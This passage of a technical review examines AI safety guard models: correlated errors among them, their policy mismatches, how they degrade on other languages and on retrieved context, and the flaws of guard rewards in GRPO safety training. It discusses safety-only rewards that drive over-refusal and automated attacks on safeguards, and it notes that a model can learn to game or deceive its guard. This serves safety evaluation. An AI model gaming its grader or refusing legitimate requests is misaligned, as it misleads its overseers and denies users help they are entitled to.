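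Few studies have measured this overlap directly. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older chat model with weak safety training. One was a guard model, and the others included simple text filters and probes. An automated attacker tried 100 harmful requests against each safeguard separately, adapting its wording each time. For each pair of safeguards, the researchers calculated how closely the two lists of successful requests matched.

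Some overlap would occur even if the safeguards had nothing in common, because the model gives some harmful answers more readily than others. To estimate how much, Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the attack with no safeguard in place. The lists from separate runs correlated at 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards clearly differed from that level, and the uncertainty was large. How readily the unprotected model answered each request explained 71% of the association among pairs that did not include the guard model. The safeguards were therefore not independent, but the experiment can't show that any two shared a specific weakness. It also doesn't provide a value of ρ for the formula, which requires both guards to judge the same text.

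Testing the complete stack is more useful to an operator than adding up the scores of its parts, because some safeguards alter the prompt and so change the text that later ones receive. More attacks succeeded against the complete stack than expected from separate tests, and it refused 83% of harmless test requests instead of the predicted 60%. Of the seven safeguards, the guard model on its own cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, one other lowered it to 65%, and five had no clear effect. The guard model let through 19% of attacks of another kind.

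General language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models on two sets of benchmark results. On one set, when both models in a pair were wrong, every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than the 12.7% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. Guards usually have only one possible wrong verdict, so this measure doesn't apply to them directly. But the findings suggest that two guards built on the same base model are a poor choice for independent checks.

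Guards that use different kinds of evidence may share fewer errors, as Anthropic's probe and classifier seemed to. But this finding is based on correlations between their scores on attempted attacks, so it is only indirect evidence about their errors.

### Whose policy defines an error

The calculations so far treat every exchange as either harmful or harmless, but whether a verdict is wrong depends on the safety policy. The earlier Qwen3Guard scores, for example, depended on whether "controversial" content counted as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table gives F1 scores from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* and adds two other guards and a third set of prompts, ToxicChat, made up of real users' messages to an open-source chatbot.

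| Guard | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B, strict | 69.5 | 68.3 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, loose | 82.8 | 80.7 | 76.3 |
| WildGuard-7B | 70.8 | 72.1 | 89.4 |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 72.9 | 80.5 | 69.0 |

Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes differ by more than 13 points on ToxicChat and more than 14 on Aegis, with a different mode ahead on each. WildGuard's scores resemble those of strict mode, while ShieldGemma, like loose mode, does better on OpenAI's set than on Aegis. WildGuard therefore looks 20 points better than ShieldGemma if they are compared on Aegis alone, but eight points worse if they are compared on OpenAI's set.

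The Qwen Team had few human-labelled controversial examples, so it used models to create the label. It split the training data in half and trained two guards on each half, one strict and one loose, by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and examples on which the strict and loose guards disagreed became "controversial". (In early tests, more safe examples had made a guard more permissive, but the report later describes the strict guard as the one trained on the larger share of safe examples.) A larger Qwen model then helped correct the labels, which raised average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

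The "controversial" label means that a modest change in training data would change the verdict. It doesn't measure actual disagreement between people with different policies, though the two seem to coincide fairly often. In a test before the label correction, a 4B guard without the "controversial" label scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis. With the label, the better mode scored 80.9 and 90.9. The gain on most other test sets was small.

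Some disagreements between guards come from mistakes rather than differences in policy. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared the verdicts of a general Qwen judge and Llama Guard 3 on 5,040 responses. The Qwen judge flagged general explanations of lock-picking as harmful, while Llama Guard 3 passed them because they weren't direct instructions. A reasonable policy could support either verdict. But Llama Guard 3 also flagged a refusal to help make a firearm untraceable, apparently because the refusal mentioned the topic, and few policies would forbid such a refusal.

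Test labels can also be plainly wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports scores on English benchmarks both with the original labels and with corrected ones. A guard's measured error rate therefore combines its own mistakes, differences in policy and mistakes by the people or models that labelled the test.

A guard that reads the policy at run time can avoid many mismatches, but it can still misapply the policy. These errors accumulate when an operator supplies several policies at once. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) counts an answer as correct only if the guard gives the right label under every policy supplied. The larger guard did this for 46.3% of inputs, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner did it for 52.2%. A guard can score this low even if it is usually right on each policy. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies,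 but with ten policies and independent errors, a guard that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score about 46%.

### Errors that pass through labels

Guards learn from labelled examples, and other models now write many of the labels. For Qwen3Guard, several Qwen models first voted on labels for unlabelled examples, with an F1 above 0.9 against a small set of human labels. The generative Qwen3Guard learned from the resulting data. It then judged sampled continuations of partial responses, as described earlier, to find the token where harm begins. Qwen3-235B, a larger general model, checked each candidate token, and the streaming Qwen3Guard learned from the final labels.

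The check can remove a starting point that comes too early, as intended. It can also reject every candidate if the larger model considers the whole response harmless.

Some of the generative guard's mistakes get through this cascade because the larger model checks only tokens that the guard has already proposed. If harm begins at token 40 but the generative guard recognises it only from token 60, the larger model never checks token 40, and the streaming guard learns to treat tokens 40 to 59 as safe. If a harmful response was originally labelled safe, the procedure doesn't look for where the harm begins.

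The two models also seem likely to make the same mistake, because Qwen3-235B was one of the models the Qwen Team used to label the original data. If Qwen3-235B consistently treats some kind of dangerous medical advice as harmless, that error can enter the generative guard's training and then pass the check.

Cunningham and colleagues also trained Anthropic's probe on another model's outputs, in this case probabilities from a classifier they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. Labels from their synthetic data pipeline worked about as well, so using the classifier's probabilities apparently did little damage overall. However, a small category of errors can pass from one model to the other without changing overall performance.

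A shared data source also affects test results. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), the training and test sets for PolyGuard, a multilingual guard, were both machine-translated from WildGuard's data. PolyGuard's developers keep the two sets apart, but a labelling pattern in the original data can appear in both, and a guard that learns the pattern then scores higher for reproducing it.

A reasoning guard can learn a wrong label together with an argument for it. GPT-4o had the labels when it wrote GuardReasoner's rationales, so it had to justify the wrong verdict for any mislabelled example. Na argues that written reasoning doesn't help a guard correct such errors, because the rationale tends to defend the verdict the guard would have given anyway. Na didn't test this by training a reasoning guard on corrupted labels, so it remains a prediction.

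### Random and systematic label errors

Na ran such a test on LeanGuard, the label-only guard described earlier. Na corrupted a random share of the training labels, trained the guard on the resulting data and measured its F1 on the usual test sets.

| Guard | 0% corrupted | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | 83.04 | 82.16 | 81.54 | 80.56 |
| Label-only T5 | 80.02 | 78.68 | 76.99 | 75.43 |

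With 30% of the labels corrupted, LeanGuard lost only about 2.5 points and T5 lost 4.6. The LeanGuard figures come from a single training run at each corruption level, but the decline is steady and much larger than the usual variation between runs.

Random errors do little damage because they mostly cancel out. Suppose a type of prompt truly deserves the label "harmful" with probability *q*, and each label flips with probability η. The guard then sees "harmful" with probability

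*q*′ = η + (1 − 2η)*q*

If η is below 0.5, *q*′ is above 0.5 exactly when *q* is, so the more common label is still the right one. A guard with enough examples can learn it.

If a training set of 127,000 examples includes 1,000 harmless questions from nurses about overdoses, randomly corrupting 30% of the labels leaves about 700 of those questions labelled correctly. If the labelling model instead treats every overdose question as harmful, all 1,000 are labelled incorrectly, and more data from the same model makes the guard more confident in the mistake. This systematic error affects fewer than 1% of the labels in the training set, while the random corruption affects 30%, or about 38,000, but the systematic error would do more harm to nurses. It might not even lower the guard's test score if the same model labelled the test set.

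Real guards' errors are at least partly systematic. *CorrectGuard* (2026) reports experiments in which separate models predicted whether a guard's verdict was correct, on a dataset that had not been used to prepare them. If the guard's errors had been random, no predictor could have beaten the rule of always trusting it. Models given examples in their prompts did beat that rule for all three guards tested, although the gains were smaller for the two stronger guards, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss. Some fine-tuned predictors did worse than the rule. Na's result is therefore reassuring about careless labelling, but offers little reassurance about a labelling model that consistently makes the same kinds of mistakes.

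### New languages

A guard's error rates also change when its traffic differs from its training data, so even a carefully chosen threshold may not produce the expected rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their adjustable safeguards to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, but the safeguards blocked a different share of other harmless text. In the opening example, a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% would add 9,990 false alarms.

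Language is the best-studied change. PolyGuardPrompts, the test set from PolyGuard's developers, contains the same 1,709 conversations in 17 languages, so differences in a guard's results between languages can't come from different subjects. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) introduced a small guard that averaged an F1 of 83.1 on the test set's responses, compared with 78.1 for the 4B Qwen3Guard. Part of that lead may come from familiarity with the labeling, because the new guard was trained on PolyGuard's training data, which has the same origin as the test set. The new guard missed 22.2% of harmful responses in Hindi and 4.6% in English.

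No guard leads on every multilingual test. In *PGuard* (2026), PolyGuard's 7B model had the highest F1 on PolyGuardPrompts for classifying prompts (0.869), but YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the highest for responses (0.793). On RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in many languages, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 0.877, above every version of PGuard.

A low multilingual score can also reflect a mismatch between the guard's policy and the benchmark's. *SingGuard* reports that Qwen3Guard-8B in loose mode scored 84.1 on PolyGuardPrompts but 52.0 on RTP-LX. The Qwen Team's own results show that the RTP-LX score varies with the mode.

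| Qwen3Guard-8B on RTP-LX | English | Chinese | Arabic | Average of 30 less common languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict mode | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| Loose mode | 74.8 | 62.4 | 43.5 | 43.9 |

The gap between English and the 30 less common languages is eight points in strict mode and 31 in loose mode. The guard evidently detects most toxic prompts in those languages but often labels them controversial where it would label an English prompt unsafe. An operator who chose loose mode after testing it in English would therefore unintentionally apply a more permissive policy to speakers of those languages.

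Translated benchmarks also tend to miss local harms. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started with questions from 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for each question, and other models wrote conversations that obeyed or broke them. The researchers then machine-translated the material into ten African languages. The table gives F1 scores.

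| Model | Conversation and policy in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (671B), a general model | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Reasoning from a written policy didn't prevent a large drop in scores. Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard did better with the policy in English, so operators using them should probably not translate it. DynaGuard did better with a translated policy. Qwen3Guard scored low even in English, partly because it was built for fixed categories rather than these custom rules.

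Translation may explain some of the decline. In every language, policies scored lower than conversations on Abdullahi and colleagues' automatic quality check. In Igbo, policies averaged 43% and conversations 92%. The researchers discarded pairs in which either part scored below 70%, but they had chosen that cutoff with native speakers of only four languages.

The models that guards protect seem to have improved faster than the guards. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual safety test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in languages such as Bengali and Swahili was within one percentage point of the rate in languages such as English and Chinese. In less common languages, a frontier model's refusals may now be more reliable than a small guard's verdicts, although no test here compared the two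 on the same requests.

### New topics and longer contexts

Changes of topic can cause even larger drops. The Qwen Team built a Chinese test set on politically sensitive topics, which its policy defines as deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures. WildGuard had an F1 of 82.0 on a Chinese translation of its own test prompts but only 17.8 on the political prompts, where Qwen3Guard-8B scored 88.6. The Qwen Team wrote both the policy and the test, so Qwen3Guard's high score is unsurprising. WildGuard's low score shows that a guard with a good average can still do badly on a category it wasn't trained to detect.

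*Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark unrelated to PolyGuard, tests guards on rules from many domains. Their performance varied widely across its risk categories. Their precision was substantially higher than their recall, so on unfamiliar rules they mostly failed by missing violations. The high precision depends on half the test set being unsafe, and it would fall sharply in ordinary traffic, where violations are rarer.

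Longer inputs can also cause guard errors. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the user's prompt. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) gave five models 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and two were general gpt-oss models prompted to act as guards. The passages didn't make the queries safer, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

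On average, the verdict changed for 10.9% of queries, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. The guards had judged most queries correctly at first, so such changes were bound to be common, but the share of harmful queries missed also rose by about seven percentage points. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing its verdict on 24% of queries. When the guards judged responses, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The models also ranked differently, with gpt-oss-20b going from second most stable on queries to least stable on responses.

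A single passage produced most of the changes in the guards' judgments, and increasing the number to ten usually added few more, so length was probably not the main cause. Irrelevant passages caused somewhat fewer changes for most of the guards judging responses, but more for Llama Guard 4 when it judged queries. Standard benchmarks reveal little of this because most of their texts come without retrieved documents.

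She et al. ran the gpt-oss models at low reasoning effort in their main tests. Switching to high effort helped only marginally, and so did telling the guards about the added context. An operator can keep the added documents from changing the guard's verdict by giving it only the user's query and the response, but the guard then can't detect harmful content in the documents.

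## Guards as a reward signal in training

Developers can use a guard's verdicts to select training examples, to rank pairs of answers, or to score a model's own attempts in reinforcement learning. A wrong verdict does different damage in each case. Most of the evidence comes from guards that output only a label.

### Selecting, ranking and scoring

Suppose a prompt asks for a fake bank email that tricks customers into revealing their passwords. A model writes several answers, and a guard judges each one.

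A developer who uses the guard to select examples fine-tunes the model only on the answers that the guard passes. If the guard wrongly passes a convincing fake email, the training set gains one bad example among thousands of good ones.

To rank answers, the developer pairs an answer that the guard passed with one it flagged, then applies direct preference optimisation, as GuardReasoner's developers did on hard cases. If the guard wrongly passes an email, training can therefore favour that email over an answer that is no worse. Scores can also cover more than the final answer. *ARMOR* (2025) builds preferences from three rewards, one of which is a safety score for each step of the model's safety reasoning.

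In reinforcement learning, when the guard wrongly passes an email, training makes the model more likely to write that email again, and the guard may pass it again. A model can also learn to deceive its grader through this feedback.

### How a group of answers becomes a training signal

Many recent safety experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Like the method that trained the guard in *RSafe*, it compares several answers to the same prompt. Each round has five steps:

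1. The trained model writes a group of *G* answers, often eight.
2. The guard's verdict on each answer gives a reward *r*ᵢ.
3. Software converts each reward into an advantage, *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ)/σ, where μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation.
4. The algorithm makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A limit stops any one round from changing the probabilities too much.
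5. A penalty keeps the model close to a frozen copy of its starting point.

The limit in step 4 uses ρ, the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. The algorithm maximises the smaller of ρ*A* and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*, where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, as in *ThinkSafe*, raising a good answer's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value brings no further gain in that round.

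Suppose the model writes eight harmful versions of the bank email. One is presented as a staff training exercise, and the guard wrongly gives it a reward of 1. The other seven get 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The wrongly passed email has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65, and each of the others has about −0.38. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards the disguised email.

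When all eight answers in a group are harmful, a perfect binary guard gives each a reward of 0, and the model learns nothing. The model can learn from such a group only if the guard makes a mistake. If the guard misses 3% of harmful answers and its errors are independent, it wrongly passes at least one answer in about 22% of such groups.

The size of the push depends on how unusual the verdict is within its group.

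| Answers passed (of eight) | Advantage of each passed answer | Advantage of each failed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Normalizing rewards within a group of sampled answers helps when only one answer passes the guard and the guard is right, because training then strongly reinforces the one safe answer. It also magnifies the penalty for rare false alarms. If the guard wrongly flags one of eight good answers about medicine, that answer gets a normalized reward of −2.65.

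A guard's random mistakes should partly cancel out, as random errors in training labels do. But if a guard always passes fake emails described as staff training, that mistake biases training in the same direction every time.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, calculated how often a group contains both safe and unsafe answers. If each answer is safe with probability *p*, the chance is

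*P* = 1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*

With eight answers, 99% of groups are mixed when *p* is 0.5, 57% when it is 0.1, and 8% when it is 0.01. The model therefore gets the least guidance on the prompts it handles worst. In the experiments, about half of the groups were entirely unsafe.

Some training set-ups also encourage exploration by giving a bonus for varied answers. If every answer is unsafe, nothing directs that exploration towards safety. Chen and colleagues show that the model then moves towards a flatter version of its starting distribution, proportional to π^α, where π is each answer's starting probability. The exponent α is the weight on staying close to the starting model, divided by the sum of that weight and the weight on variety. For example, if the two weights are equal, α is 0.5, and two harmful answers with starting probabilities of 90% and 10% move towards 75% and 25%. The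 team observed this pattern on difficult prompts, where the model's answers became more varied but no safer.

One remedy is to remove prompts before training starts if their answers all get the same verdict. This saves computation but removes the prompts on which the model most needs help. Chen and colleagues instead add a ready-made safe answer and train the model to imitate it, which provides a training signal even when all eight attempts fail.

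### Binary, graded and probability-based rewards

A binary reward gives every flagged answer the same score, so an email with one suspicious sentence gets 0, and so does a complete fraud campaign. A graded reward can score them differently. For example, a developer using Qwen3Guard could give 1 for "safe", 0.5 for "controversial" and 0 for "unsafe".

A grader can also score several qualities separately. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use

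*R* = *R*ₛᵣ + α₁*R*ₙₘ + α₂*R*_c + α₃*R*ᵤ

The reward's four parts measure whether the model's reasoning assesses the danger, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers something useful. The α values set the parts' relative weights. A language model scores each part using guidelines that a different model wrote for that prompt, such as a list of harmful details the answer might contain. Such a reward can indicate which part of a response to improve, but it also has more parts that can be wrong.

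ThinkSafe's online comparison uses the guard's probabilities:

*r* = *P*(safe) / (*P*(safe) + *P*(unsafe))

If the guard gives "safe" a probability of 0.6 and "unsafe" 0.2, the reward is 0.75. The total also includes a format reward, which is 1 if the reasoning is correctly formatted and 0 otherwise.

Probabilities can distinguish answers that all receive the same verdict. Suppose seven harmful answers score 0.01 and the eighth scores 0.03. A binary reward gives no training signal for this group. With the probability reward, the eighth answer gets an advantage of about +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the original scale, so this is the same advantage it would get if the guard had passed it.

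This is useful if the eighth answer is in fact a little less harmful. If the guard rated it better only because of its wording, the model gets a large update that has nothing to do with harm. Jiang and colleagues' complaint that label-only guards give extreme probabilities therefore needs some qualification for this kind of training. Even scores that are very close together can produce a strong signal, so the signal's value depends on whether the guard ranks the answers correctly.

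Reasoning guards may have more trouble here because their scores are extreme, as Chegini and colleagues found. Small, possibly accidental differences in score would then determine the advantages within a group.

### Filtered examples against online training

ThinkSafe mainly uses a guard to select training examples. A frozen copy of the model receives each harmful prompt with an added instruction that says the prompt is harmful and tells the model to refuse. The copy writes its reasoning and a refusal, and Llama Guard 3 discards any response it classifies as unsafe. ThinkSafe then fine-tunes the model on the remaining responses without the added instruction, so that it learns to refuse unaided. For harmless prompts, the frozen copy answers normally.

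They compared this with online training, in which the model writes new answers throughout training. One online method was GRPO with the guard's probability as the reward. The other was self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the model with the refusal instruction supplies a target for every word the trained model writes. The safety figure below averages the rates of harmful answers on three test sets and the rate of refusals on harmless prompts, so lower is better. All results are for Qwen3-0.6B.

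| Method | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning average (higher is better) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a penalty for drifting on harmless prompts | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
| GRPO with a guard reward | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| Online self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

Using the guard to select training examples produced a safer model than using it as a reward, and took about a seventh of the time, although plain ThinkSafe lost a point on reasoning. But the guard's filtering contributed little, because the refusal instruction had already made nearly all the responses to harmful prompts acceptable. The guard discarded only 4.84% of these responses for this model and 0.16% for Qwen3-8B.

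Without the instruction, selection did not make the model safer. The researchers sampled five ordinary answers per prompt and kept the prompt only if the guard passed all five. After training, Qwen3-8B's safety average, where lower is safer, rose slightly from 19.6 to 21.3, whereas ThinkSafe reduced it to 4.5. A prompt whose answers each have a 95% chance of passing is kept 77% of the time, but at a 50% chance it is kept only 3% of the time. The guard was therefore mostly selecting prompts that the model already handled well.

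Llama Guard 3 both filtered the examples and judged the harmfulness of the trained models' answers, which could make the results look better than they are. When the researchers filtered with WildGuard instead, the 0.6B model's safety average was 29.8, almost unchanged. ThinkSafe's improvement therefore doesn't depend on using the same guard to filter and to judge. The researchers didn't repeat the GRPO run with another guard.

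The comparison looks different on larger models. Chen and colleagues report the same safety average for four of them, along with results for their own method, Beacon.

| Model | Starting model | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58 | 24.94 | 5.05 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57 | 15.52 | 4.50 | 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.73 | 24.69 | 29.46 | 16.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.10 | 16.12 | 19.09 | 6.27 |

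GRPO did better than ThinkSafe on safety for both DeepSeek models and much worse for both Qwen models, while ThinkSafe had the higher reasoning average on all four. GRPO's poor result on Qwen3-4B comes from one test set, where the share of harmful answers rose from 8.31% to 31.95%. The share fell on the other two. The ThinkSafe scores match the originally published ones almost exactly, so Chen and colleagues probably reused them, and differences in set-up may explain some of the gaps between the two methods.

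Beacon adds the ready-made safe answers to GRPO, but it also changes the rewards and how harmless prompts are treated. Its results suggest that online training can work well when it has more guidance than a guard's verdict, but they don't show which of these changes matters most.

### Qwen3Guard's safety training

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contains the most complete public test of a guard reward. The Qwen Team used verdicts from the 4B version of Qwen3Guard to train Qwen3-4B, a model that can answer directly or write out its thinking first. The guard writes no reasoning, but it also indicates whether a response is a refusal.

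The guard-only reward is 1 if the guard judges both the thinking *t* and the final answer *y* "safe", and 0 otherwise. "Controversial" counts as a failure. (Researchers disagree about whether a grader should see the thinking at all.)

The hybrid reward adds WorldPM, a reward model that scores helpfulness:

- min(−10, WorldPM) if the thinking or the answer is unsafe
- min(−5, WorldPM) if the answer is a refusal
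- WorldPM in all other cases

An unsafe answer therefore scores at most −10, and a refusal at most −5. It is unclear from the report whether this formula counts "controversial" as unsafe.

The training prompts came from two parts of WildJailbreak, a public dataset, one containing plainly harmful requests and the other containing disguised ones. The team sampled eight answers to each prompt and dropped prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. This left 13,700 examples for thinking mode and 6,700 for direct answers. They trained with group sequence policy optimisation, a relative of GRPO.

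The team used WildGuard and Qwen3-235B, a large general model, to judge safety, so that the model would not be graded by the guard used to train it. The last four columns measure general ability: win rate on open-ended requests (Arena-Hard), mathematics (AIME), programming (LiveCodeBench) and difficult science questions (GPQA). All figures are percentages.

| Training | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Refused | Arena-Hard | AIME | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
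|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without thinking** | | | | | | | |
| None | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Guard-only reward | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Hybrid reward | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| **With thinking** | | | | | | | |
| None | 59.0 | 43.8 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Guard-only reward | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
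| Hybrid reward | 97.4 | 83.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The 96.6% refusal rate probably doesn't cover harmless requests alone. The report doesn't specify which prompts the rate covers, but the test set has only 210 harmless ones, and no whole number of refusals out of 210 gives 5.3%, 6.5% or 96.6%. The other 2,000 prompts are harmful, so much of the refusal is likely to be appropriate.

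If the 96.6% refusal rate covers the whole test set, it still suggests over-refusal. The model would have refused about 2,135 prompts, so even if it refused all 2,000 harmful ones, it must also have refused at least 135 of the harmless ones, or 64%. The same calculation for thinking mode gives about half. But the guard-only model kept nearly all of its ability in mathematics and programming, so it was clearly still answering ordinary questions. The refusals seem to have spread mainly to requests that resembled the training prompts.

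The hybrid model's measured safety depends on the judge. When the model answers without thinking, training reduces the share of answers that WildGuard rates unsafe from 35.3% to 1.9%, or by about 95%. The share that Qwen3-235B rates unsafe falls from 52.5% to 13.5%, or by about 74%. Qwen3-235B also rated more answers unsafe before training, so its stricter standard explains part of the difference. Both judges rate the guard-only model almost perfectly safe, presumably because a refusal is much easier to judge than a careful partial answer.

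The Qwen Team concludes that the hybrid model keeps its general capability. That is fair for Arena-Hard, where the model's score improved in both modes, but optimistic for the science questions, where its score in thinking mode fell by 4.7 points. The team gives no margin of error for that figure. The guard-only model lost 2.8 points on the same test, so the helpfulness score can't be the only cause of the drop.

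Sun and colleagues try to prevent such losses by training on reasoning tasks at the same time. Each kind of training has a gradient, a list of small changes to the model's weights that would reduce its errors. If *g*ₛ is the safety gradient, *g*ᵣ is the reasoning gradient, and their inner product is negative, then a step towards safety makes reasoning worse. The method removes the conflicting part:

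*g*ₛ′ = *g*ₛ − min(0, ⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩) *g*ᵣ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²

With *g*ᵣ = (1, 0) and *g*ₛ = (−1, 2), the inner product is −1 and the corrected safety gradient is (0, 2). The step still improves safety but no longer undoes progress in reasoning. Sun and colleagues say this effectively eliminates the loss in reasoning, but the guarantee holds only for very small steps and only for the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

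### Refusals and safe partial answers

A safety-only reward favours refusal because refusing is the most reliable way to earn it. A careful explanation of how to recognise fake bank emails might pass the guard 90% of the time, while "I can't help with that" almost always passes. Both get a reward of 1 when they pass, so the explanation gets no extra reward for being more useful.

The habit of refusing then spreads to harmless prompts that look similar to harmful ones. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) traces part of the problem to gradients. The updates that teach a model to refuse harmful requests are more similar to updates that would make it refuse harmless look-alikes than to updates that would make it answer them. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that models refuse a harmless prompt more often when its meaning is close to cues they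 have learned to associate with refusal. Training on harmless examples chosen to resemble those cues reduced over-refusal, but the study detected refusals by keywords, which can miss evasive answers.

Refusals spread to harmless prompts much more in some models than in others. In Chen and colleagues' tests, plain GRPO raised refusals of harmless prompts from 0.4% to 25.6% on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B but left them at 0.8% on Qwen3-4B.

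Qwen's hybrid reward changes which answer scores highest. Suppose WorldPM gives the complete fake email a 4, a polite refusal a 1, and advice on recognising such emails a 2. The hybrid reward turns these into −10, −5 and 2, so the advice scores highest. All the training prompts were harmful, so the reward penalised even correct refusals. To avoid the penalty, the model had to give a safe answer other than a refusal.

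The Qwen Team gives an example in which a user asks how to make a grandmother's fall down the stairs look accidental, supposedly for a thriller. The original model invents a mechanism for the staircase and a plan to mislead investigators. The trained model's response is more useful to a real novelist than a refusal, because it discusses the character's motives, ambiguous evidence and the aftermath. It also advises the writer to leave out harmful instructions.

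The penalty is less sensible when there is no useful safe answer. A vague reply with a WorldPM score of −3 earns a higher reward than any refusal, so the model may learn to give evasive answers to requests it should decline. The guard also makes mistakes in identifying refusals. On WildGuard's test set, about one in six of the responses that the 4B guard labeled as refusals were not refusals.

Other designs can score a helpful refusal higher than a bare one. Sun and colleagues' usefulness score rewards a clear refusal that adds constructive advice. OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a dangerous answer scores badly however helpful it is, and a refusal that points the user to a safe alternative can still score well. Qwen's fixed penalty is simpler, but its −5 limit applies equally to that refusal and a bare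 "no".

A developer can also use different rewards for different prompts. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes training with a safety reward for harmful prompts and a general preference model's score for harmless and ambiguous ones. This balanced safety and refusal better than using one preference score for all prompts. However, the developer must sort the prompts correctly beforehand, because a harmless prompt placed in the harmful group would teach the model to refuse.

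### Reasoning graders and the missing experiment

Graders that work from written rules are older than most reasoning guards. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, published in 2024, break the desired behaviour into short statements about an answer, such as that it apologises or sounds judgmental. A language model checks each statement, and software combines the results into a reward.

Later in 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which uses a judge model to select training examples and to score answers. First, a model receives the relevant safety policy with each prompt and writes its reasoning and an answer. The judge, which is also given the policy, keeps the good examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally, the judge scores new answers during reinforcement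 learning. By October 2025, OpenAI was using this approach for its main reasoning models and reported that it significantly improved on earlier safety training.

Clear public examples of a dedicated reasoning guard supplying the reward are hard to find. SAVeR² is close, since its grader applies detailed guidelines to each answer. However, the grader is a general language model, and its description mentions scores but not written reasoning. The reasoning judges in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments supplied rewards, but they graded general quality rather than compliance with a safety policy.

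Reinforcement learning is more often used to train the guard itself, as in *RSafe*. OpenAI first trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. *GSPR* (2025) describes a guard rewarded for the correct format, safety label and category of harm. When only outcomes were rewarded, the guard's reasoning sometimes switched language or repeated itself, which suggests that rewarding correct labels only weakly supervises the reasoning that precedes them.

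*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that a reasoning guard would be a better grader. Before reinforcement learning, this guard was generally at least as accurate when it gave its label immediately as when it explained first. Rewarding correct labels brought its explanations and verdicts into better agreement. A developer who wants to use a reasoning guard as a reward would therefore need to compare it with the same guard in label-only mode, by training a model with each and having an independent judge assess the results.

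## How a model in training learns to game its guard

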